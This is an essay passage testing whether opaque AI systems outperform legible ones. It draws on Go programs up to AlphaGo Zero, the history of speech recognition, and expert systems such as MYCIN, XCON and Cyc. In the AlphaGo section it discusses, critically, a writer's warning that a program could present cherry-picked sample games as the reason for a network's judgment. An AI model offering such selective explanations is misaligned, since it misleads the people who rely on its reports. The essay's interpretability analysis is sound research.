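Amateur Go ranks count down from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Plaat puts GNU Go, a free program of the older kind, at around 10 kyu. Monte Carlo programs reached 2 or 3 dan within a few years, then stalled at about 4 or 5 dan. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a later tournament in which GNU Go had an Elo rating of 431, the Monte Carlo program Pachi had 1298, and two commercial programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, had 1888 and 1929. On this scale, a gap of 230 points gives the stronger side a 79% chance of winning. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors, but Sutton's lesson is about the ability to use more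 computation.

The new programs still contained some Go knowledge. In *MoGo*, Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report testing their Monte Carlo program against GNU Go, with 70,000 playouts per move. With uniformly random playouts, MoGo had almost no knowledge of Go, yet it won 46.9% of the games against GNU Go, which relied on a pattern database. The developers then improved the playouts, partly by adding patterns, and MoGo's win rate rose to 65% in August 2006 and 81% by November.

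The GNU Go manual, which documents a Monte Carlo mode that the program later acquired, describes these patterns as three-by-three grids with the candidate move in the centre. Even that mode's "uniform" setting excludes one kind of move, filling in your own single-point eye, which is an enclosed empty point that helps protect a group from capture. Crazy Stone learned how much weight to give its patterns from only 652 recorded games. But when MoGo's developers used a learned evaluation to choose the playout moves, the program did better than with random playouts and worse than with hand-written rules, even though the rules alone played worse than the learned evaluation alone.

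Two papers co-written by David Silver describe the amount of knowledge in these programs differently. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) calls it "minimal prior knowledge", while *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) calls it "substantial domain expertise". Both descriptions are fair, because the programs had few patterns compared with GNU Go's database but many compared with a program that had none.

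So the method that mostly replaced hand-coded knowledge was still inspectable. Someone who asks why a Monte Carlo program chose a move can look up how often the search tried each alternative and what share of the playouts it won, and can replay the playouts if the program saved them. But winning 58% of 40,000 mostly random games is not a reason a Go player would give, and an older program could presumably at least show the pattern that suggested its move. The new programs may therefore have been somewhat less legible. Still, their success came from a simple procedure and a lot of counting, rather than from anything hidden in a large set of learned numbers.

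### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win. AlphaZero later did both with a single network.

The developers first trained the policy network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games. They then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. The value network learned to predict the winner from games generated with this copy. The search used the original policy network, which worked better there than the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose from a more diverse set of promising moves.

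AlphaGo also kept playouts, scoring each new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one fast playout. It chose playout moves using small patterns with learned weights and a few hand-written features. This method took two microseconds a move, compared with three milliseconds for the policy network, but it predicted the human expert's move only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the network.

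In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It also won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

The developers also rated versions of AlphaGo with some parts missing. In versions without the policy network, the search took its move probabilities from patterns similar to those in the playouts.

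| Source of move probabilities | How the program scores new positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network | Playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network | 2177 |
| Patterns | Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Patterns | Value network | 1655 |
| Policy network | No search | 1517 |
| Patterns | Playouts | 1457 |

The version with patterns and playouts is close to an ordinary Monte Carlo program. Replacing its patterns with the policy network added 959 points. This is good evidence that a more opaque program can be stronger even when hand-coding isn't the main difference. Both the patterns and the network drew on human games and had some hand-chosen inputs, but a small pattern and its weight are much easier for a person to read than a thirteen-layer network. The main flaw in the comparison is that the network version also had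 eight graphics processors, while the pattern version had none.

The results for scoring positions were mixed. When AlphaGo used the policy network, playouts did better than the value network by 239 points and won 61% of the games between the two versions. When patterns replaced the policy network, the value network did better by 198 points. AlphaGo was strongest when it used both playouts and the value network. In 2015, then, the opaque method was clearly better for suggesting moves but not for judging positions.

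### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, dropped the playouts and the human games. It has a single network that produces both the move probabilities p and the estimate v of the result. The program starts from random play and plays against itself, searching before every move. The share of visits that the search gives each move, π, is usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities. Training therefore adjusts the network to reduce

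(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

along with a penalty on large weights. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, and the sum runs over all moves a. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better examples to learn from.

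The human knowledge left in AlphaGo Zero consisted of the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that the game is the same when a position is rotated or reflected. The program was allowed to fill in its own eyes, a move that all earlier programs had excluded.

The full AlphaGo Zero program reached an Elo rating of 5185. Its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, reached 3055, slightly below the 3144 of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and kept the hand-made features and playouts. It reached 4858 and lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Since both programs depended on large networks that nobody can read, the match comes close to separating the effect of hand-coded knowledge from that of legibility, and it supports Sutton.

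The relevant comparison for the claim that opaque programs beat legible ones is between AlphaGo Zero and the earlier Monte Carlo programs. Both relied mainly on search and used little human knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero was far more opaque and rated more than 3,200 points above Crazy Stone. It seems unlikely that the patterns left in Crazy Stone explain its lower rating, since adding patterns had made MoGo stronger. The comparison is therefore evidence for the claim, independent of any argument about hand-coding.

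Other differences confound this comparison. AlphaGo Zero had learned from 29 million games against itself over 40 days, and it ran on specialized chips. Much of its progress over earlier versions also came from changes in network design that had little to do with legibility, since the old and new designs were both unreadable. When the developers compared designs on the same training data, changing the type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

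Nobody gave a readable evaluation function the same training as the value network. Playouts are a different way of estimating who is winning, not a readable version of what the network learned. The network has an advantage partly because it doesn't have to play the games again. In the original AlphaGo, a single value-network estimate was almost as accurate as playouts in which the strongest policy network chose the moves, and it needed 15,000 times less computation. The results show that storing experience in a network works better than generating it afresh with playouts, but they don't show how well a more readable way of storing it would have worked.

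### How much of AlphaGo people can read

One writer on AI safety uses AlphaGo to argue that demands for legible reasoning have limits. He says AlphaGo's tree search is naturally legible because the argument for a move is a sequence of board positions. The network's output is more like a feeling about how promising a position is, based on a huge number of past games, and nobody can trace it back to particular ones. People could therefore follow part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but not the most important part.

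Silver and colleagues display what AlphaGo computed for one move in an informal game against Fan Hui: the value network's estimate for each possible next position, the averages from the search and from the playouts, the policy network's probabilities, and the line of play AlphaGo expected. Fan Hui replied with a different move, but said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. Readers can follow the expected line, but the display doesn't show why the value network rated one position above another.

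It is less clear whether the network is the most important part. In the table above, adding the policy network to a search with patterns and playouts gained 959 points, while adding search with playouts to the policy network gained 899. In AlphaGo Zero, adding search to the network gained 2,130 points. Search is the legible component, and these gains show that it contributes substantially to playing strength. Still, the writer is right that someone who keeps asking why will eventually reach a number from the network, as happened in the analysis of Leela's failed chess search.

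He also argues that shifting resources from the network to the tree search would make AlphaGo play worse, much as a Go master would play worse if he had to choose the moves he could best justify. AlphaGo's tests support the claim about resources. With the same number of CPUs and search threads, cutting the GPUs that ran the networks from eight to one lowered its rating from 2890 to 2181.

His warning about explanations is more troubling. Programmers could easily modify AlphaGo to find a few sample games that agree with the network's judgment and present them as the reason for it. Suppose a move wins 600 of 1,000 playouts. A program could show five of the wins, and a viewer might find them convincing, but it could make an equally vivid case against the move from the 400 losses. Neither selection would show how the network reached its judgment.

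This objection to choosing examples after the fact has less force against the full search record. A skeptical user can look up the strongest reply to a move, rather than accept a line of play that makes the move look good, and can check how much of the search supports each answer. But the record is also selective, because the policy network steers the search away from moves to which it assigns a low probability. If a good reply is among them, the record may contain almost nothing about it.

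Search is therefore only a partial counterexample to the claim that opaque methods beat legible ones. The Monte Carlo programs that overtook GNU Go do count against it, at least if being inspectable is enough to make a program legible. They evaluated positions by playing games to the end, and anyone could replay and score those games. AlphaGo Zero's search is just as easy to follow from move to move, but most of its lines stop mid-game, at an estimate from the network. A user who doubts that estimate can search further, but the new lines will usually end in more estimates from the same network.

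## Speech recognition: rules, Markov models and neural networks

Harpy, the system that won the DARPA speech programme of the 1970s, combined ideas from hidden Markov models and from methods built on human knowledge, and it depended heavily on hand-written rules. Sutton simplifies this history in his third example, where he says that hidden Markov models beat the knowledge-based methods.

### The DARPA programme

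In 1971 a study group set the targets for a five-year programme. A system had to accept continuous speech from many speakers, handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words with a restricted grammar, and make semantic errors in fewer than 10% of sentences. A wrong word didn't count as a semantic error if the system still understood the request. Raj Reddy led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon University, which built two of the four final systems. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy calls the goals highly ambitious, since almost nobody had worked on continuous speech before. These were the results in 1976:

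| System | Words that could come next, on average | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| SDC | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 196 | 56% | 500 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate reflects two mistakes in fewer than 25 sentences, all from one speaker, and the rate rose to 26% with a richer grammar. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") had a harder task than either, because its grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point.

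Hearsay-II divided the work among modules that posted their hypotheses on a shared "blackboard". One module cut the sound into segments and labelled them, and others proposed syllables, looked up words or checked the grammar. For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the modules first proposed 90 words, only four of them correct. They then extended the most credible fragments word by word until they had a complete sentence. The record of this run has 39 steps, each giving the module, what prompted it and its result, so a patient reader can follow all of it. HWIM had similar modules, but a central program selected which to call.

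Harpy's developers compiled its knowledge into a single network in advance. They started with a grammar of permitted sentences and replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations. They then applied juncture rules, which describe how sounds change where words meet, as when "did you" becomes "didja". The finished network had 15,000 nodes, each labelled with a speech sound, and every route through it was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. To find the best route, Harpy used beam search. It went through the recording segment by segment, extended every surviving route, and dropped those that scored too far below the best. It typically compared only about 3% of the nodes with the sound.

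People wrote Harpy's grammar and juncture rules, but Lowerre's thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976) describes semi-automatic methods for using recordings to learn the pronunciations and the templates for individual sounds.

The programme did include a hidden Markov system, Dragon, which James Baker built at Carnegie Mellon and demonstrated in 1974. Over a variety of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, the group's earlier system of cooperating modules. Dragon was five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I, but the comparison fits Sutton's account quite well. Harpy, a later and much more successful system, kept Dragon's single network but dropped the transition probabilities, which are half of what defines a Markov model.

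The participants have described Harpy in different ways. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, group it with Dragon as a hidden Markov system. But Reddy wrote in an earlier paper that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model, and Lowerre's description supports this. Harpy is perhaps most fairly described as a Markov network in which every permitted step has the same weight.

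Harpy's lead over Hearsay-II probably had several causes. Its compiled network made it fast enough to keep many more alternatives open, the kind of advantage Sutton has in mind. But it also had better juncture rules, and its developers had tested and tuned it much more. Reddy concluded that speech was one of the few areas of AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate. So Sutton is right about the field's direction over the following decades, but he simplifies what happened in 1976.

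The contest also does not support the claim that opaque systems beat legible ones. Harpy's answer was a path through labelled nodes, and its search procedure was simpler to explain than Hearsay-II's.

### A hidden Markov model, step by step

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of states, each standing for a sound or part of a sound. A transition probability gives the chance of moving from one state to another, and an output probability gives the chance that a state produces a particular noise. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the noises.

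A simple Markov model of the word "see" could have one state for the consonant, S, and one for the vowel, EE. In this example, the recogniser can distinguish only a hiss from a hum. The model starts in S. At each step it stays there with probability 0.6 or moves to EE with probability 0.4, and once in EE it stays there. S produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a hum with probability 0.1. EE produces a hiss with probability 0.2 and a hum with probability 0.8.

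The recording is hiss, hiss, hum. To get the probability of a path, multiply the transition and output probabilities along it:

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S, S, S | 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.6 × 0.1) | 0.029 |
| S, S, EE | 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.8) | 0.156 |
| S, EE, EE | 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2) × (1 × 0.8) | 0.058 |

The best path assigns the first two moments to the consonant and the third to the vowel.

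In a real recording there are far too many paths to list. The Viterbi algorithm avoids this by keeping only the best path into each state at each moment. If V(t, j) is the probability of the best path that ends in state j at time t, then

V(t, j) = b(j, x) · max over i of [V(t − 1, i) · a(i, j)],

where a(i, j) is the transition probability from i to j, and b(j, x) is the probability that j produces x, the noise at time t. In the example, the model can reach EE at the third moment from S, with 0.486 × 0.4 = 0.194, or from EE, with 0.072 × 1 = 0.072. The algorithm keeps the path from S and multiplies by 0.8, which gives the 0.156 in the table.

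A full recogniser joins these small models into words using a pronunciation dictionary, and joins the words into sentences using a language model that captures which words tend to follow others. The Viterbi path then gives both the words and the time of each sound.

People choose the model's states, but a training procedure sets the probabilities. It starts from rough values, estimates how likely each state is at each moment of the training recordings, adjusts the probabilities to fit, and repeats. Huang and colleagues recall that many linguists and AI researchers doubted that anything so simple could represent language. Huang and colleagues reply that the model is only an approximation. If something earlier in a sentence matters, the designer can create separate states to record it. Choosing states therefore builds in knowledge, even when all the probabilities come from data.

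By the mid-1990s, laboratory systems of this kind could transcribe continuous speech from any speaker, with large vocabularies, at word error rates of 5% to 10%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Harpy's rate had been 3%, but with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, a narrow grammar and some tuning to each speaker. The newer systems were doing a much harder task, so comparing these rates doesn't measure the gain from statistics.

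### How legible a full-size recogniser was

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a strong recogniser for telephone conversations from just before neural networks took over. It modelled each phoneme (a distinct sound of the language) separately depending on its neighbours, so the vowels in "cat" and "man" had different models. Each model had three states, for the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Merging similar states left 9,304 in total.

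The states had meaningful labels that a person could test. The path through the states showed which stretches of a recording belonged to each one, so anyone could cut them out and listen. This largely addresses the worry that a label records only what the programmer hoped a part of the system would represent. When the system made a mistake, an engineer could also ask whether the acoustic model, the dictionary or the language model had caused it.

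The output probabilities were harder to understand. The recogniser described each moment of sound with 39 measurements, and each state used a mixture of 40 bell curves (Gaussians) to give the probability of those measurements, for a total of 372,160 curves. Each curve needed a mean and a spread for every measurement, plus a weight, which comes to about 29.4 million numbers. Nobody could take these in, or say in words why one state had matched a sound slightly better than another. In Lipton's terms, the recogniser was largely decomposable but nowhere near simulatable.

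The change from rules to statistics therefore removed a lot of hand-coded knowledge, especially the grammars, but left a labelled structure that people could inspect. The systems became harder to read, mainly because they grew so much.

### Neural networks replace the acoustic model

Around 2012, researchers replaced the mixtures of bell curves with neural networks. The network's only job was to estimate how probable each of the 9,304 states was at a given moment. The states, the dictionary, the language model and the search all stayed, and the old recogniser even supplied the training labels. Hinton and colleagues give these results for models trained on the same 309 hours of speech:

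| Acoustic model | Parameters (millions) | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of bell curves | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| The same, with ten neighbouring moments as extra input | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| The same, with improved training labels | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| The same, after removing most of the weights | 15.2 | 18.5% |

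The final network made a third fewer errors than the mixture model, with about half as many parameters. This is the best evidence from the history of speech recognition that opaque models outperform legible ones. Both acoustic models were learned, and the hand-coded parts around them were nearly the same, so the gain can't come mainly from removing human knowledge.

There is also a technical reason to think that legibility made these models less efficient. Hinton and colleagues explain that a mixture uses its parameters inefficiently because each one applies to only a small fraction of the data. A weight in a neural network helps with a large fraction. But a bell curve can be interpreted because it is narrow. It belongs to one named state and describes one way that state can sound, whereas a weight that contributes to thousands of states has no such description.

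But the gap of nine percentage points doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a legible model, because nobody had looked for the best acoustic model that people could understand. Researchers had adopted the mixtures because they were easy to fit and could approximate almost any distribution, not because they were readable. The network with one hidden layer was also at least as opaque as the mixtures, yet it performed worse.

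The labelled states remained useful for some years. On voice searches, networks that predicted states for sounds in context clearly did better than networks that ignored the neighbouring sounds. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) still combined its networks partly at the level of these states. The system reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, a standard test of telephone conversations where error rates had stalled at about 15% in the mid-2000s. Professional transcribers had scored 5.9% the year before, so a recogniser could evidently match people while keeping part of its readable structure.

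### One network for the whole task

End-to-end systems removed that structure. Listen, Attend and Spell describes one common design, in which an encoder network turns the sound into a sequence of vectors. A decoder network then writes the transcript letter by letter, using an attention mechanism to select the vectors most relevant to each letter. The system needs no phonemes, labelled states or pronunciation dictionary.

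*State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) compares a sequence-to-sequence system with the conventional one Google was using. The new system reduced the word error rate from 6.7% to 5.6% on voice searches and from 5.0% to 4.1% on dictation. Its main model was also smaller, at 0.4 gigabytes instead of 7.2, although both systems passed their results to a further 80-gigabyte model for rescoring.

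This step removed hand-coded knowledge and legibility together. A user can still see roughly which moments of the recording influenced each letter, but can no longer trace the output through named sounds or correct a dictionary entry. So we can't tell from the comparison which loss, if either, improved the system.

Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2017), in *No Need for a Lexicon?*, come closer to separating hand-coded knowledge from legibility. They trained two versions of the same kind of network. One produced letters, and the other produced phonemes, which a hand-made dictionary and a language model then turned into words. With a simpler network, the word error rates were almost equal, at 9.8% for letters and 9.7% for phonemes. With a stronger network, the letter version did better, with an error rate of 8.0% compared with 8.6%. Both versions were large neural networks that nobody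 could read, though the phoneme version showed which sounds it had found.

The result supports Sutton, because the dictionary became a handicap as the network improved. The handicap was much bigger across dialects. On Indian English the phoneme version had an error rate of 31.6% and the letter version 18.4%, and on British English the rates were 18.1% and 14.1%. In one British query the phoneme version transcribed the party name "Ukip" as "You kip". But the dictionary still helped with spelling rare words and names, such as "Lindbergh".

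Speech recognition moved to neural networks in two stages. In 2012 the acoustic model became less legible, but most of the hand-coded structure survived, and errors fell by a third. End-to-end systems then dropped both the legibility and the hand-coded structure, and errors fell by a further 16% to 18% in Google's tests. Speech recognition gives more support than chess does to the idea that readable components can limit a system's performance, but the evidence comes from one component that was already barely readable.

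Today's leading recognisers are neural networks trained end to end. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems. Those that pair a Conformer encoder, which combines convolution and attention, with a transformer decoder had the lowest average error. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) describes a transcription model built on a general audio model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER* (2026) reports that Google's model had a word error rate of 2.6% in an independent test in August 2026.

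Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) describes a model for 65 languages, released on 3 December. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *全球最佳转录AI模型* (2026), gives its average word error rate as 4.5% on a multilingual test. Users can supply up to 10,000 keywords that the model might otherwise get wrong, such as the names of drugs, products and streets. People are therefore still adding by hand much the same kind of vocabulary that the old dictionary handled best.

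## Expert systems: how legible hand-coded rules were

The simplest way to infer from Sutton's essay that opaque systems beat legible ones is to treat "hand-coded" and "legible" as the same attribute. The two are easy to equate because the hand-coded parts of chess and speech programs were fairly readable. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, are a better test of whether they are the same, because these programs consisted almost entirely of rules that people had written. They reproduced a specialist's decisions by applying rules that specialists had supplied.

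### MYCIN and its "why" answers

MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a typical rule in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the rule supports its conclusion. MYCIN stored its rules in the programming language Lisp, but the developers built them from only 60 basic components. Each component had an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence.

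MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was still unknown, establishing whether it held became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for rules that would settle it or prompted the doctor for the answer. It recorded every goal and rule in a tree, so when a doctor typed WHY in response to a question, it could go one step up the tree and print the rule there.

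William Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 paper, reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three rules:

1. If the patient is not a compromised host, then the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
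2. If the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids.
3. If the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

The doctor then answers no, so MYCIN can conclude, without asking, that the patient has not had steroids, and the third rule no longer applies. If the doctor later asks how MYCIN reached this conclusion, the program cites the second rule and the question that led to it.

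This is much more than a user can get from a modern chess engine's evaluation network. Each step in the reasoning is a sentence that a doctor can dispute. Someone who thinks a patient can take steroids without being immunosuppressed knows which rule to object to.

### What the rules left out

Clancey wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, but he found that the rules contained much less than a student needed. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that as a newcomer he knew what all the words meant but "couldn't understand why the rule was correct".

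The rule exists because the drug collects in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth, so it could display the rule but not the reason for it. A doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, and may decide to give the drug to a child with a deadly infection.

That gap concerns medicine rather than the program. A doctor could follow exactly how MYCIN arrived at its advice and still not know whether the advice was sound. But Clancey also found gaps that made the program itself hard to understand. One rule says that certain bacteria may be the cause if five conditions hold:

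- the infection is meningitis;
- the evidence is only circumstantial;
- the meningitis is bacterial;
- the patient is over 17;
- the patient is an alcoholic.

The rule's five conditions all look like evidence, and nothing in the rule marks their different roles. Only the alcoholism is evidence about the organism. The age condition stops the program from asking about a child's drinking. The first three conditions set the context and also control the order in which MYCIN pursues its goals.

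When several rules could settle a goal, MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had entered them. The order of its questions therefore did not always reflect a medical strategy, and it might have misled a student who tried to learn a method of diagnosis from it.

Even the certainty factors were ambiguous. Clancey says those in causal rules generally mixed probability with costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A value of 0.4 might therefore mean that an organism was fairly likely, or that it was less likely but dangerous to miss.

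Clancey's group needed many hours with the original authors to unravel the rules when reorganizing them into a new system, NEOMYCIN. Clancey also reports that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct.

Wallis and Shortliffe say that designers often left causal mechanisms out of rules of this kind to make the program more efficient. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe a more ambitious kind of system that reasons in very small steps, and say it was usually too slow for large practical problems. So even hand-coded systems had some tension between performance and legibility.

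However, a rule's justification can be recorded even if the program doesn't use it in its reasoning. Clancey describes a demonstration program that did something like this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It explained the alcoholism rule by printing that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient susceptible to infection. The original rules lacked such explanations mainly because nobody had needed to record them, and adding them is much easier than fixing the opacity of a neural network.

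### XCON and the cost of changing rules

MYCIN's rules were hard to justify, but a specialist could still follow them one by one. XCON better illustrates what happens as the number of rules grows. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it, originally under the name R1, for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It checked customers' orders for VAX computers, added or substituted parts where necessary and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. McDermott says in *The Formative Years* that a typical VAX system had about 90 components and that DEC's factories had used the program regularly since January 1980.

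XCON was a commercial success. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

XCON also became harder to maintain. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. They found its performance satisfactory, but it was "increasingly becoming more difficult to change". Wright (1993) describes the most serious drawback of the approach as the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid.

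The way XCON worked helps explain the difficulty. It built a configuration step by step, and at each step it looked for rules whose conditions matched the configuration so far. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, writes that the program "simply recognizes what to do". Whatever one rule added could make another rule apply or stop it from applying.

Suppose one rule puts a disk drive into a cabinet if there is room, and another adds a second cabinet if the first is full. A maintainer then adds a rule that puts a power supply into the first cabinet at an earlier step. For some customer orders, the disk drive no longer fits, so the program adds a second cabinet it didn't need before. All three rules are easy to read, and the two old ones haven't changed, but nobody could have predicted the extra cabinet by reading the new rule alone.

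Forty rules form 780 pairs, and a careful person could go through them all. 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Most of these pairs will never interact, but a maintainer has to know which ones do, and some interactions involve more than two rules. Programmers can limit the problem by dividing the rules into groups. A page from the University of Auckland translates one XCON rule about fitting disks into cabinets. The rule's first condition names the current step of the configuration and, according to a comment, identifies the group of rules that could apply. As in MYCIN, some of what looks like knowledge about the subject is there to control the program.

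The complaints about maintenance are only indirect evidence that people couldn't understand XCON. DEC's products changed constantly, so even a perfectly clear rule base would have needed a lot of work. But a steady flow of new products doesn't explain why changes became harder, while interactions among a growing number of rules would. XCON therefore seems to be an example of a hand-coded system that was largely opaque as a whole.

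DEC's response is also relevant to the premise that competition drives out legible designs. The company developed a new rule language, RIME, and started writing XCON's successor in it to make maintenance easier. Because DEC had to change half of XCON's rules every year, it had a commercial reason to want rules its staff could understand.

### Cyc

Cyc was a far larger attempt to write knowledge down. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to give a machine common sense. Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that the project had taken 100 person-years. The team had written about a million axioms by hand, covering some 100,000 general concepts, and the program had inferred millions more. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, which cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years.

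Lenat hoped that people would only have to write the first part. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Tsai (2025) quotes Liu as saying that Lenat predicted Cyc would eventually learn by reading ordinary texts and conducting scientific experiments. Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough, but it never came. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is kinder and calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself.

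Cyc had commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would type a request in ordinary English, and the system was supposed to return suitable patients with a clear chain of logical reasoning for each choice.

Such a chain, if short enough, would make an individual answer quite legible. But someone who read one assertion in the knowledge base every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than forty years to read 30 million of them, about as long as the project lasted. Even then, the reader would not know which assertions Cyc would combine to answer a new question.

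Cyc's failure fits the bitter lesson well. People had to keep entering knowledge by hand because the machine never reached the stage at which it would take over. Language models have since picked up a great deal of common sense by learning from text. But they differ from Cyc in both legibility and the source of their knowledge, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two, a flaw it shares with many of Sutton's. The 2,000 person-years went into writing the assertions, so Cyc's history doesn't show how well a readable knowledge base would have done if a machine had been able to fill it.

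### Names that the program ignores

Rules in near-English can also look more legible than they are. Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) warned about this in 1976. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his complaint about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that researchers gave to parts of their programs. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. McDermott said the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see if he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

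*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that links the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If the second symbol is renamed G1073, the link looks much less like knowledge. If every name is random, nobody can tell whether the program is about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

Wentworth's essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* applies this test to logical and probabilistic models, using the diagram of rain and a sprinkler. He points out that the same code could equally describe how the season affects someone's bedroom temperature and exercise, and how these affect their sleep, so the labels can't be what connects the model to the world. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody assumes they know what an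 unlabelled neuron means.

This argument only partly works against MYCIN. With random names, the rule about *Neisseria* would become "if G1 is G2 and G3 is G4, there is strong evidence that G5 is G6." The program could carry out the same calculation, but it would be useless because a doctor could not answer the question "Is G1 G2?" The words in MYCIN's questions connect the program to the patient through the person who reads them, which the word "sprinkler" in a diagram does not do.

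The argument is stronger against concepts that a program works out for itself. In Clancey's example from MYCIN, the meaning of "significance" gradually broadened as people added rules, until it covered both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program could still perform correctly because its rules only had to link the right data to the right item. But a person who read the word in its ordinary sense would have misread the rules.

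### Size and authorship

In a reply to Wentworth's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that a probabilistic model with five parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs five thousand for the same problem. He adds that if the probabilistic model had a trillion parameters and the network a quadrillion, presumably neither could be understood, and it would be misleading to recommend the probabilistic model as the interpretable one. He suggests that Wentworth's title should have said that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

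Byrnes's two models solve the same problem, which is important for comparing them fairly. MYCIN's 40 meningitis rules are far easier to read than a large language model, but the language model can do vastly more. A fairer comparison would be with a network trained to do only what those rules do, and that network might also be fairly small. Lipton makes a similar point when he compares unwieldy rule lists with compact networks.

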